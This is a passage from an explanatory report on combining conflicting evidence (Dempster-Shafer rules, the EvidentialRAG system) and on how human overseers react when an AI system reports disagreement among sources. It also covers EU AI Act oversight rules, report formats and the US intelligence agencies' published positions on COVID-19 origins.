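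A conflict can be a good reason to trust both sources less, as in the Bayesian model of a failing lab. But the builder should decide in advance how trust will change, preferably based on past results. In *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that learns how reliable each source has been in similar cases. This component contributed more to the system's performance across 16 datasets than any other. The sources were decision trees with many recorded mistakes, so the method would have much less to learn from if a lab had tested only a few batches.

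According to Shafer, many US federal intelligence agencies adopted the Structured Evidential Argumentation System, in which analysts rate evidence on a simple scale and software combines their ratings using discounting and Dempster's rule.

Researchers still disagree about Dempster's rule. Xu, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Make evidence theory probabilistic again*, defend it as an extension of Bayes' rule, while *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* (2025) proposes replacing it with possibility theory. Critics and defenders disagree less about the danger of careless use. In *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Judea Pearl, a prominent critic of belief functions, quotes a warning from Philippe Smets, one of their main defenders, that using them and Dempster's rule "blindly can be very dangerous indeed".

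### Other places to put the conflict

Most of the alternatives begin with the same multiplication but treat K differently. The table shows the results of five rules for Zadeh's doctors and the two labs.

| Rule | What happens to the conflict | Two doctors | Two labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | Discards it and rescales the rest | Tumour 1 | Contaminated 0.5, clean 0.5 |
| Yager | Moves it to the set of all answers | Tumour 0.0001, any of the three 0.9999 | Contaminated 0.09, clean 0.09, either 0.82 |
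| Smets | Keeps it separate, on the empty set | Tumour 0.0001, conflict 0.9999 | Contaminated 0.09, clean 0.09, conflict 0.82 |
| Dubois and Prade | Moves it to "one or the other" | Meningitis or concussion 0.9801, meningitis or tumour 0.0099, concussion or tumour 0.0099, tumour 0.0001 | Contaminated 0.09, clean 0.09, either 0.82 |
| Murphy | Averages the masses first, then applies Dempster's rule | Meningitis and concussion just under 0.5 each, tumour 0.0002 | Contaminated 0.5, clean 0.5 |

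Sentz and Ferson consider Yager's rule an honest treatment of the evidence because it doesn't rescale anything. But it turns conflict into ignorance, which is a serious drawback for an overseer. Suppose two other labs have learned almost nothing, and each puts 0.05 on "contaminated", 0.05 on "clean" and 0.9 on "either". Yager's rule combines these into 0.0925, 0.0925 and 0.815, practically the same as the result for Lab A and Lab B.

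Dubois and Prade's rule is more informative for the doctors because it puts 98% of the mass on "meningitis or concussion", so a physician can see which two diagnoses to investigate. But when there are only two possible answers, "one or the other" includes every answer, so the rule gives the same result as Yager's.

Smets's rule is the only one in the table that separates conflict from ignorance for the labs. In his interpretation, mass on the empty set can mean that the true answer is missing from the list. For the first batch, the missing answer could be patchy contamination. *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination* (Pichon and Denœux, 2010) formally justifies the rule by the principle of committing to no more than the evidence supports. Smets also separated belief from decision, so a system can keep the full mass function and convert it to probabilities only when someone has to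 decide, by dividing the mass on each set equally among its members. For the labs, this would give a probability of 50% for the decision and a conflict of 0.82 for the record.

Murphy's method gives a sensible diagnosis but removes the conflict before anyone can measure it. After averaging, both batches have masses of 0.5 and 0.5, so a check at that stage would find no difference between them.

No rule suits every task. Sentz and Ferson describe two sensors that cover slightly overlapping areas and have to rank targets by priority. Each sensor detects targets that the other can't see, so their conflict is irrelevant and Dempster's rule may be the best choice. *A Protocol for Selecting a Rule of Combination* (El-Mahassni, 2019) has analysts choose a rule based on whether they know all the possible outcomes. When a system reports to an overseer, keeping K and the original masses matters more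 than the choice of rule, because she can then apply any of the rules later.

### What K measures

K is the chance that two independent draws, one from each source's masses, would contradict each other. It is not a measure of how much the sources disagree, although it looks like one. The next table compares K with the largest gap between the probabilities the two sources give to the same claim, after dividing uncommitted mass equally among the answers.

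| What the two sources report | K | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.8 |
| Contamination 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Contamination 0.5 and 0.5, after thorough tests | 0.50 | 0 |
| Ten diseases, 0.1 each from both doctors | 0.90 | 0 |
| No evidence from either lab | 0 | 0 |
| Contamination 0.9, and no evidence from the other lab | 0 | 0.4 |

Two doctors who agree that ten diseases are equally likely have a higher K than Lab A and Lab B, which contradict each other, because each doctor is undecided. K also rises with the number of sources. Ten labs that all report 0.9 have a K of 0.65, so a threshold that works for two sources will raise false alarms with ten.

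However, K treats ignorance correctly. A lab with no evidence can't contradict anyone, and K is zero in both cases where a lab has none. A reader who looked only at the gap would infer some disagreement in the last row, where one lab just knows more than the other.

Weiru Liu therefore proposed in 2006 that analysts call two sources conflicting only if both numbers are high. Of the six pairs in the table, only Lab A and Lab B qualify. Sébastien Destercke and Thomas Burger worked out in 2013 what properties a measure of conflict should have, without assuming that the sources are independent. Assuming independence has a large effect on K. If nobody knows how the labs' errors are related, K for the first batch could be from 0.8 to 1, so the labs conflict either way. For two labs at 0.5, K could be from 0 to 1, so they may not conflict at all. Li and colleagues add that K doesn't reflect how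 specific the sources' claims are, and propose a measure that combines K with specificity.

With two labs and one question, the overseer can see what she needs to know from the figures 0.9 and 0.1, and neither K nor its replacements add much. A measure of conflict is more useful when a system handles thousands of cases and people can check only some of them. Usama and Jung found that reviewing the 20% of samples flagged by their conflict measure would catch 80% of their system's mistakes, compared with about 20% for a random sample of the same size. They had trained the system to use conflict as a signal, so a builder shouldn't expect the same result from a K calculated afterwards.

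### How EvidentialRAG handles conflicting passages

*EvidentialRAG* applies these ideas to retrieved documents. It fetches five passages, and a small language model extracts the answer each one supports and scores the strength of the evidence. *EvidentialRAG* then merges different wordings of the same answer. For each passage, the formulas from subjective logic turn the scores into masses on single answers and an uncommitted mass.

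The system then combines the passages one at a time. At each step it calculates K and h, the product of the two uncommitted masses. The new uncommitted mass is

U = h + λK

where λ is the share of the conflict that becomes uncertainty. The remaining mass goes to the individual answers in proportion to their support. At λ = 1 this is Yager's rule, and the default is 0.6. Toshiyuki Inagaki had proposed an adjustable family of rules in 1991, but Sentz and Ferson found no well-justified procedure for choosing its setting. EvidentialRAG's designers chose λ by testing values on separate development questions.

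After the last passage, U determines which of three instructions the main language model receives. If U is below 0.35, the model gives the best-supported answer directly. If U is at least 0.35 but below 0.65, it reports that the sources disagree and summarises the competing claims. If U is 0.65 or higher, it abstains and explains what further evidence it would need.

### Results on ambiguous questions

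The designers tested the system on questions from the CRAG benchmark whose retrieved evidence was unreliable or contradictory. They compared it with ordinary RAG, Self-RAG (which critiques its own passages and answers), and Corrective RAG (which checks the quality of the search). They counted an answer as a hallucination if it made at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or didn't support.

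| System | Hallucination | Disagreement reported | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 68.4% | 12.1% | 5.2% |
| Self-RAG | 52.1% | 28.4% | 18.4% |
| Corrective RAG | 45.3% | 35.2% | 25.1% |
| EvidentialRAG | 34.8% | 51.2% | 39.2% |

A language model judged the answers. After people checked 200 of them, the designers adjusted EvidentialRAG's hallucination rate up from 33.1% and its rate of reporting disagreement down from 52.5%. These corrections are small compared with its lead, but EvidentialRAG still failed to report almost half of the disagreements.

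A system that declines more questions has fewer chances to hallucinate, and EvidentialRAG's abstention rate is 14 points above Corrective RAG's. Its designers respond that it also scored higher on factual accuracy, and that 72.5% of its refusals were justified, compared with 55.3% for Corrective RAG. Their threshold tests also support them, since with thresholds of 0.50 and 0.80 the system abstained on only 28.4% of the questions and hallucinated on 32.1%. But the most cautious setting, puzzlingly, had both the most abstentions (48.5%) and the most hallucination (38.2%). The paper describes this as the expected trade-off between safety and usefulness, but in that trade-off more abstention would reduce hallucination. The abstention figures also include answers that say disagreement prevents a definite conclusion, so they overlap with the reports of disagreement.

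With ordinary Dempster's rule, the same system hallucinated on 45.6% of the questions and reported 31.2% of the disagreements, slightly worse than Corrective RAG on both. With Yager's rule, it did about as well as with the default, hallucinating on 35.2% of the questions and reporting 49.8% of the disagreements. Keeping the conflict therefore matters much more than the exact value of λ.

The instructions to the main model matter even more than the special combination rule. Hallucination rose to 54.1% without the three routes, compared with 47.2% without the rule. A builder might get much of the benefit by detecting conflict in a simpler way and telling the model to report it, although the paper didn't test this.

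The improvement comes with little loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. EvidentialRAG matched the correct answer exactly on 53.8% of standard CRAG questions, compared with 54.1% for Corrective RAG, and took 2.1 seconds per question instead of 3.5.

The system depends on the small model reading each passage correctly. In a check of 100 passages, the claims it extracted matched human annotations 91.4% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, about a third of questions would have at least one misread passage among the five. The system also treats all passages as equally reliable and assumes that none copied another.

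### Testing the routing score

The formulas and default settings are enough to work out by hand how EvidentialRAG would route simple cases. The figures below are calculations for invented sources, not results from the paper's experiments.

Suppose one source puts 0.8 on answer A, another puts 0.8 on answer B, and each leaves 0.2 uncommitted. K is 0.64 and h is 0.04, so U is 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64, or 0.424. Now suppose two weak sources both put 0.35 on answer A and leave 0.65 uncommitted. K is zero and h is 0.65 × 0.65, so U is 0.4225. The system would send both cases to the second route and tell the model that the sources disagree, although in the second case they support the same answer. A user who asked about a batch with two weak signs of contamination could then read that the sources disagree, when both suggest contamination.

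This happens because U adds conflict and ignorance together. The system already calculates the average K between pairs of passages, which would separate the two. It is 0.64 in the first case and 0 in the second. The designers use it only as a diagnostic and leave it out of U to avoid counting the conflict twice. Leaving it out of U is sensible, but the routing could still use U and the average K separately.

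The order of the passages also changes the result. The next table shows U when one source supports B, the others support A, and every source assigns a mass of 0.8 to its answer.

| Order of sources | U | Route |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, B | 0.469 | Report disagreement |
| A, B, A | 0.223 | Answer directly |
| A, A, A, A, B | 0.480 | Report disagreement |
| B, A, A, A, A | 0.022 | Answer directly |

When B comes early, the system turns the conflict into uncommitted mass, which later passages supporting A convert into support for A. If B comes last, the mass stays uncommitted because no passages follow. The last two rows use five passages, as the real system does, and a single dissenting passage leads to almost complete confidence when it comes early but a report of disagreement when it comes last. Passages normally arrive in order of relevance, so the system would be most likely to hide a dissenting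 passage that the search ranked first.

Dempster's rule gives the same result in any order, so it doesn't have this problem. Yager's rule can also depend on the order, but Sentz and Ferson describe his solution, which is to combine all the sources first and move the conflict only once, at the end. If EvidentialRAG did this, A, A and B would score 0.469 in every order, and four sources against one would always score 0.480. The system would then report the dissenter wherever it came in the order.

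This change wouldn't fix how the system handles the second vaccine batch. If both labs spoiled their samples, all the mass stays uncommitted, U is 1 and the system correctly abstains. But if both labs ran thorough tests and found the evidence evenly balanced, K is 0.5 and U is only 0.3, so the system answers directly. "Contaminated" and "clean" each have a mass of 0.35, so the instruction to give the best supported answer leaves the model to choose between two equally supported ones. The builder can prevent this by also requiring the leading answer to be clearly ahead of the next one before the system answers directly.

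## How readers and overseers respond to reported disagreement

An overseer who sees two labs' estimates, 0.9 and 0.1, can work out whether an audit is worth buying, but she may still make a worse decision than if she had seen only the average, 50%. She could stop trusting both labs, put off the decision, get lost in the detail or pick the lab whose answer suits her. Most experiments on these problems measure how people feel about the sources or how often they follow advice, and few measure whether people decide correctly. A loss of trust doesn't by itself show that someone made a mistake, because the source may not have deserved that trust.

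### Losing trust in both sources

If both labs had reported that the probability of contamination was between 0.1 and 0.9, the overseer would know about as little as she does now, but she would probably like the reports better. *Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) found in three studies that people generally prefer two sources that agree on a vague answer to two equally believable sources that give conflicting precise ones, and that they consider the conflicting sources less credible. Smithson suggests that conflict makes people suspect a source is incompetent or dishonest, and that it forces them to disagree with somebody, whereas they can agree with two vague sources and accept the uncertainty.

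*Conflictive Uncertainty* (Zhu, Shou and colleagues, 2025) measured the size of the effect. In the first experiment, 100 adults from the US and UK read what two bloggers said about a medicine, a gamble, a share and a pair of headphones. For half of them, both bloggers gave a 30 to 70% chance of a good result. For the rest, one blogger said 30% and the other said 70%. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average credibility rating was 41 for the vague bloggers and 24 for the conflicting ones, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. Participants also gave the known probability of success they would accept in place of each uncertain option. The average was 45% with vague sources and 38% with conflicting ones.

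The result seems to hold for larger groups and more serious subjects. Shou, Gulliver and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Investigation of Treatment Decisions under Ambiguity and Conflict*, presented 805 Australians with hypothetical COVID-19 treatments. Conflicting evidence made people less willing to take a treatment and less trusting of its sources than precise or vague evidence did. Smithson co-wrote both replications, so they are not fully independent of his original work. *Neural Correlates of Decision-Making Under Ambiguity and Conflict*, a brain-imaging study that used gambles with matched expected values, also concluded that ambiguous and conflicting information affect decisions differently.

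Not everyone finds conflicting sources less credible than vague ones. In a second experiment by Zhu and colleagues, 36% of the 195 participants rated the conflicting sources at least as credible, and these people tended to be more trusting in general. Describing both sources as doctors raised their credibility but didn't remove the effect. Vague doctors scored 62 and conflicting doctors 51, compared with 49 and 38 for sources with no stated occupation. The gap was 11 points in both cases.

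A third experiment, with 240 people, tested whether credentials could restore trust in conflicting sources. One group rated two such sources, then learned that both were doctors and raised their credibility rating from 39 to 55. This was about the same as the 54 it had given to vague sources with no stated occupation. Good credentials can therefore make up for the loss of trust, although the comparison favours the conflicting sources because only they had medical titles. A report on the vaccine batch could therefore state that both labs are accredited, if they are.

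Contamination is a bad outcome, which may change how the overseer reacts. Smithson found that when the outcome was bad, participants were almost evenly split between preferring conflicting sources and preferring vague ones. When a bad outcome was very likely, they preferred conflicting sources, perhaps because one source then offered some hope. They still considered conflicting sources less credible. Shou and colleagues found no sign that the effect of conflict on preferences depended on whether the figures described patients who recovered or patients who stayed ill.

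Lower trust may be reasonable when two sources give incompatible precise figures, since at least one of them must be wrong. These experiments can't show whether it is, because their scenarios had no correct answer. Participants also gave a single rating for both sources together, so the results don't distinguish people who dismissed both from people who believed one and rejected the other.

Hiding uncertainty can also damage trust if readers discover it later. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) asked 328 UK adults to imagine a government official announcing a new vaccine. One group heard that it was 60% effective, and the other that it was between 50 and 70% effective and that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate. At first, the two groups trusted the official equally and were equally willing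 to be vaccinated. They then read that the best research put the figure nearer 40%. Trust and willingness fell in both groups, but fell about a third of a standard deviation further in the group that had heard the precise figure.

The experiment compared a range with a single figure, so it didn't test showing people conflicting sources. The two announcements also differed in tone, which may explain some of the result. The experiment still suggests that a system can't protect trust for long by reporting "50%" if the overseer will probably find out about the two labs later.

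### Putting off the decision

In August 2016, Friedman and Zeckhauser surveyed 223 national security professionals at the US National War College to test how disagreement affects the wish to act. Most were US military officers, about a third came from civilian agencies, and 12% were officers from other countries.

The participants read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to restrict air travel after a reported terrorist plot. Each description gave a probability, such as a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were in a certain compound. It then described the three parts of analytic confidence separately, and the researchers randomly varied each one:

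- **Reliability of the evidence.** The analysts had either little reliable evidence or a large amount. Friedman and Zeckhauser define reliability by how little a judgment depends on the analyst's prior assumptions.
- **Range of reasonable opinion.** There was either minimal or significant disagreement among the analysts.
- **Responsiveness.** The analysts either did or did not think that further investigation could change their estimate substantially.

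Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether decision makers should act, whether they should gather more information first, and whether acting would be unethical or hard to defend in public. They supported action more strongly when the probability was more favourable, when the analysts disagreed less, and when further investigation was unlikely to change the estimate. More reliable evidence had a similar effect, but it narrowly missed statistical significance.

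Disagreement had its largest effect on the wish to gather more information, though the researchers had expected it to matter most for ethics and politics. The table shows average support for gathering more information.

| | Estimate could change substantially | Estimate unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Significant disagreement | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Minimal disagreement | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Disagreement among the analysts raised support for waiting by 0.70 points, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations, when they did not expect to learn more, but made no significant difference when they did. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that the professionals followed a sensible two-step rule, asking first whether they would learn anything by waiting and then whether the analysts agreed.

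A critic could cite the same figures as evidence that reporting disagreement causes pointless delay, because these professionals wanted to wait even when told they would learn little. Their reaction is easier to defend if they wanted to ask the analysts why they disagreed, as Obama did before the Abbottabad raid. An overseer could similarly spend ten minutes on the phone with both labs. The survey can't show whether waiting was a mistake, because its questions had no correct answers and participants lost nothing by waiting.

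Saying that the estimate was unlikely to change reduced support for waiting by 0.88 points when disagreement was minimal, but by only 0.31 points when disagreement was significant, and the smaller reduction could be due to chance. This gives builders a reason for caution, because if a system reports a conflict and adds that no further test would help, the overseer may wait anyway.

Friedman and Zeckhauser also tested whether untrained people can tell the three parts of confidence apart. They asked 1,000 people recruited online to make ten political forecasts each and rate each part on a five-point scale. Respondents gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and the differences followed consistent patterns. For example, they thought their forecasts of whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election rested on plenty of reliable information and were unlikely to change, but that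 reasonable people could disagree about them. Ordinary readers can therefore follow the distinctions a system makes when it reports these parts separately.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, found that national security professionals were less willing to support risky actions, and more open to gathering information, when they received probabilities as numbers instead of words. But when participants estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were least accurate. An overseer who puts her own trust in Lab A at 80% may become overconfident in the same way.

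### Too many advisers

Experiments with AI advice come closer to measuring the quality of decisions because their questions usually have known answers. Researchers distinguish over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting correct advice).

*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) tested second opinions in three randomised experiments. When people always saw a second opinion beside the AI's recommendation, they relied less on the AI both when it was wrong, which reduced over-reliance, and when it was right, which increased under-reliance. It didn't matter whether the second opinion came from another person or another AI model.

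A second opinion that makes people trust all of an AI's answers less can improve or worsen their decisions, depending on how accurate the AI is. Suppose an AI answers 70 out of 100 yes/no questions correctly, and a second opinion makes people reject an extra 10% of its right answers and an extra 10% of its wrong ones. They avoid three mistakes and make seven new ones. If the AI were right less than half the time, the same reaction would improve their decisions.

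The results were better when people could choose whether to ask for another person's opinion. In some cases this reduced over-reliance without increasing under-reliance, possibly because people asked when they had a reason for doubt. But an overseer who reads only "50%" has no such reason for doubt, so a system that gives details only on request should at least tell her that the labs disagree.

For *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) recruited 348 people online to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. Participants made a prediction, read the predictions and reasons of one, three or five AI advisers, and then made a final choice. Every adviser was right in exactly 70% of the test cases.

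People were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further benefit. When the advisers largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to follow the majority, which is good evidence for showing minority answers. Wide disagreement, presumably three against two, confused people and made them worse at judging when to follow the advice. Giving the advisers a more human tone made them seem more useful in some tasks but did not increase conformity on average.

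This is the clearest evidence for the overload objection, but the researchers didn't assign the splits at random. The advisers disagreed because they read particular cases differently, and those cases were probably harder. People may therefore have done worse partly because the advice was worse, as well as because they saw the disagreement. The experiment also provides little evidence about how people respond when two equally trusted labs disagree, since a vote of one against one has no majority to follow.

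### Treating agreement as proof

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) separated disagreement from the quality of advice. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI system that combined a photo of each car with its specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the system's separate conclusions from the photo and from the specifications. Half of each group also received written explanations.

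The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether the two assessments agreed or not. Seeing that the assessments agreed made people follow the advice more often, including when it was wrong, but seeing disagreement didn't change their decisions. Overall, showing the separate assessments improved appropriate reliance by an amount just short of statistical significance, and it didn't help people tell good advice from bad.

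The participants were right to ignore disagreement, because the combined advice was no less reliable when the assessments conflicted. Their mistake was to be impressed by agreement. In practice, agreement usually does carry some information, as it did in Kohli's panel of nine models. The car experiment doesn't show whether people would use a disagreement that did signal a likely error, so its result is less discouraging for reporting disagreement than it looks.

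Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, saying what the conflict means for the system's reliability, and explaining why it arose. This would avoid drawing attention to agreement that proves little. But regular users would soon learn that the sources agree whenever there is no warning, so the system may still need to tell them when its sources are not independent.

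### Detail that replaces checking

Uncertainty can also appear in different places within an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of displaying it against a control that showed none. The 192 participants, 48 in each group, had university degrees but did not work in medicine. Each answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which was right on four of them. They could also open the links in its answers or search the web.

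| Where the uncertainty appeared | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| One score for the whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| A score for each argument | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| A score for each word | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Displaying scores for each word significantly increased people's agreement with the AI. The other two displays made people less confident in their own answers. None of the displays significantly changed the number of correct answers or the time people took.

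The display with a score for each argument is the most similar to a report of disagreement. Its diagram showed a central claim surrounded by arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty score. People who saw it opened links on 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% without any display, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. One participant saw no need to check because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information". But all the arguments came from one model, so reading those against the claim was no substitute for consulting another source.

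People still noticed problems when uncertainty was displayed, searching the web about twice as often when the AI was wrong (33.9% of questions) as when it was right (15.7%). Villavicencio and colleagues think that a clear display may have let people judge the answer without leaving the page. That would help if the uncertainty scores were accurate, but they came from the model itself, and models are often overconfident even when wrong. No display was therefore likely to improve accuracy. The three displays also used different methods to calculate uncertainty, so the results don't isolate the effect of where it was shown.

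The unchanged answering times suggest that more detail doesn't always slow people down. However, Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier study in which showing people every step of an AI's work made them more critical, but also added to their mental load and didn't improve results. Whether extra detail burdens people may depend on what it contains.

Original passages seem to be more useful than an AI's account of them. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) had people check AI-generated answers, some with known errors, using the full source document, relevant passages retrieved by a tool, or an AI's explanation of whether the source supported the answer. With the passages, they worked faster than with the full document and did about as well. They were also fast with the explanation, but they trusted the AI too much and were less accurate. Long answers could make this worse. For the vaccine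 batch, this suggests quoting the sentence in which each lab gives its result rather than having an AI summarise the dispute.

### Picking the convenient source

A manager under pressure to ship could see 0.9 and 0.1 and quote only Lab B. This is plausible, and Zhu and colleagues cite research in which people found sources less credible when the sources contradicted their beliefs. But none of these experiments gave participants a strong reason to want one answer and then measured which source they chose.

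The limited evidence suggests that people without such a reason lean the other way. According to *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes*, people tend to make more pessimistic estimates from conflicting sources than from vague ones. They may feel they have to choose one source and that the more pessimistic figure is the prudent choice. An overseer who does this would treat the first batch as more than 50% likely to be contaminated, and might recall vaccine that people need.

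Combining the figures into a single number moves the risk of a convenient choice from the manager to whoever sets the weights, whose choice fewer people can see. If the report contains both figures, anyone who reviews the manager's decision can ask why she preferred Lab B.

### Evidence on professional overseers

Only the two studies of national security professionals tested people who might use such reports in their work, and both measured reactions to imagined situations. The other experiments mostly recruited members of the public. Villavicencio and colleagues excluded people with medical jobs, so their results may not apply to doctors, who can judge the arguments better but may also be more confident.

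Experts may want more detail than other readers. Mishra and colleagues cite work in which clinicians accepted an AI's separate findings from medical images more readily than its overall conclusion, because they preferred evidence they could weigh themselves. This preference doesn't show that the separate findings improve their diagnoses. An experienced overseer learns over months which lab tends to be right, which a half-hour online study can't reproduce. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often a quality manager would release a contaminated batch after seeing 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 50%.

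Adding a competent person doesn't guarantee a better result either. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

### What the EU AI Act requires

European law nevertheless relies on human overseers to catch mistakes. Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, covers high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, and some medical devices. The vaccine manufacturer's system might fall outside these rules, because the Act's list of regulated products does not include medicines.

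Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
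- interrupt the system safely.

Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 doesn't explicitly require a system to show that its sources disagree. The better argument is that it does so implicitly, because an overseer can't interpret the output correctly if the report is the same whether two labs agree or conflict. But the text doesn't settle the point, and a provider could argue that "50%" meets the requirements if the instructions explain that it is an average.

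The Act's closest thing to a rule on disagreement covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. A disagreement between these reviewers therefore blocks the action, but the rule doesn't address disagreement among the sources behind the match.

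The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the EU negotiated in 2026, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Providers should check the consolidated text for the date that applies to their system.

Because of the requirement about automation bias, a provider that displays "all sources agree" should also say how many of those sources are independent.

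## Output formats that keep disagreement visible

One test of a report format is how much of the original disagreement an overseer can reconstruct from it. The table shows the first vaccine batch in eight formats.

| Format | The first batch | When it fits | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | "50%" | Somebody has to act now, and no reasonable weighting of the sources would change the action | It looks the same whether the labs agree or conflict |
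| Range | "10% to 90%" | Many sources give estimates spread fairly evenly | It hides how many sources there are and whether they cluster at the ends |
| Score with responsiveness | "50%; an audit would move this to 90% or 10%, with equal probability" | The system knows which investigations are possible | The overseer can't apply her own trust in each lab |
| Table of named positions | "Lab A 90%, Lab B 10%" | There are few sources and the overseer knows something about them | Equal rows suggest equal support, and copies look like extra sources |
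| Main judgment with dissent notes | "Roughly even chance. Lab B disagrees because its vials were clean." | The overseer needs an answer that she can challenge | The next summary may drop the note |
| Grid of evidence against agreement | "Medium evidence, low agreement" | A long report has too many findings to describe each dispute | It doesn't show who disagrees or why |
| Side-by-side answers | Both lab reports, next to each other | The question is open-ended and the reader has time and expertise | The reader has to find the difference, and a weak answer gets as much room as a strong one |
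| Abstention with a reason | "No answer, because the labs conflict. An audit could show which is right." | No useful answer is possible and waiting is cheap | Holding the batch is also a decision, with its own costs |

The range is the most misleading of these because it seems to convey the uncertainty openly. Suppose ten labs test a batch, and nine report 10% while one reports 90%. The range is 10% to 90%, the same as for Lab A and Lab B. But if the overseer trusts all the labs equally, the average is 18% instead of 50%. At the original costs, where a recall is better above 40%, she should ship this batch and recall the one tested by Labs A and B. Dropping the highest and lowest figures to guard against outliers makes the problem worse, because the range for the ten labs shrinks to 10% and the dissenting result disappears. With only two labs, the simplest fix is to write "10% or 90%" instead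 of "10% to 90%".

Abstention needs a reason because the overseer should respond differently to conflict and to ignorance.

Most of these formats work better together. For example, a main judgment can sit above a table of positions that includes a column for responsiveness. Two public bodies have used such combinations for years on questions with far more sources than the vaccine batch.

### Agency positions on the origins of COVID-19

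In 2021 the US president asked the intelligence agencies to update their judgment of how the COVID-19 pandemic began. After a 90-day study they still disagreed, so ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID 19 Origins* lists their positions in a few paragraphs instead of giving a joint answer. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates joint assessments, thought with low confidence that the first human infection most likely came from an infected animal. One agency had moderate confidence that a laboratory incident was the most likely cause, probably at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Three agencies couldn't settle on either explanation.

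The summary begins with what the agencies agreed on, such as the judgment that nobody developed the virus as a weapon. It explains that they differed mainly in how they weighed intelligence reports, scientific publications and the gaps in both. It adds that knowing the specific route by which an animal infected a person could settle the question, as could proof that a Wuhan laboratory had handled the virus or a close ancestor before the outbreak.

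The longer, declassified version of the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* (2021) gives the case for each side. Analysts who favoured a natural origin pointed to earlier outbreaks that began with animals, and to the many hunters, farmers and merchants in regular contact with them. Those who favoured a laboratory incident pointed to risky research under what they considered inadequate safety conditions, and noted that the first recorded clusters were all in Wuhan. In a two-day exercise using analysis of competing hypotheses, analysts found that most of the reporting was consistent with both explanations, so more reports of the same kind would have done little to settle the dispute. An annex lists information that would help more, including which animals were present at four named markets in Wuhan.

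This is a good model for an AI system, but it has a serious gap. "Most likely" shows which explanation an agency prefers, but not how strongly. An agency that put a natural origin at 55% and one that put it at 90% could both have used those words, so an official dividing a budget between laboratory safety and the wildlife trade would have learned little about the odds. The summary also puts "low confidence" and "most likely" in one sentence, which Directive 203 seems to forbid.

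The positions have changed twice since then.

| Date of positions | Natural exposure | Laboratory incident | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Four agencies and the NIC (low confidence) | One agency (moderate confidence) | Three agencies |
| March 2023 | Four agencies and the NIC | Department of Energy, FBI | CIA and one other agency |
| January 2025 | Four agencies and the NIC | Department of Energy, FBI, CIA (low confidence) | Apparently one agency |

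The 2023 positions come from a report that ODNI (2023) declassified that June. It names the agencies on the laboratory side, which the 2021 summary did not, but it omits every agency's confidence level. It also says that Energy and the FBI reached the same conclusion "for different reasons", but doesn't give those reasons. The public therefore can't tell whether the two agencies have separate evidence, which would make them support each other, or incompatible arguments, which might undermine both.

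The latest change came in January 2025, when the CIA moved from undecided to favouring a laboratory origin. CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak* reported that the move was not based on new intelligence. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* describes an NIC memo from the same month, which the group obtained by suing ODNI and published in 2026. According to the memo, further review and talks with experts led the CIA "to more precisely define its position". The memo also said that both explanations remained plausible and that two agencies, whose names ODNI redacted, had changed their confidence in some judgments because of new reporting.

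An AI system that updates a list of positions should record why each one changed, as in the log of the labs' first and second answers. An agency that reconsiders old evidence adds less support than one that finds new evidence, but a reader who only counted agencies would see the laboratory side grow from two to three and might infer that the evidence had become stronger.

### Dissent within a source

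Giving each agency a single row also hides disagreement within the agency. The 2021 summary reported such disagreement for the three undecided agencies, where some analysts favoured a natural origin, some favoured a laboratory origin and some thought the two equally likely. It gave no such breakdown for the other agencies.

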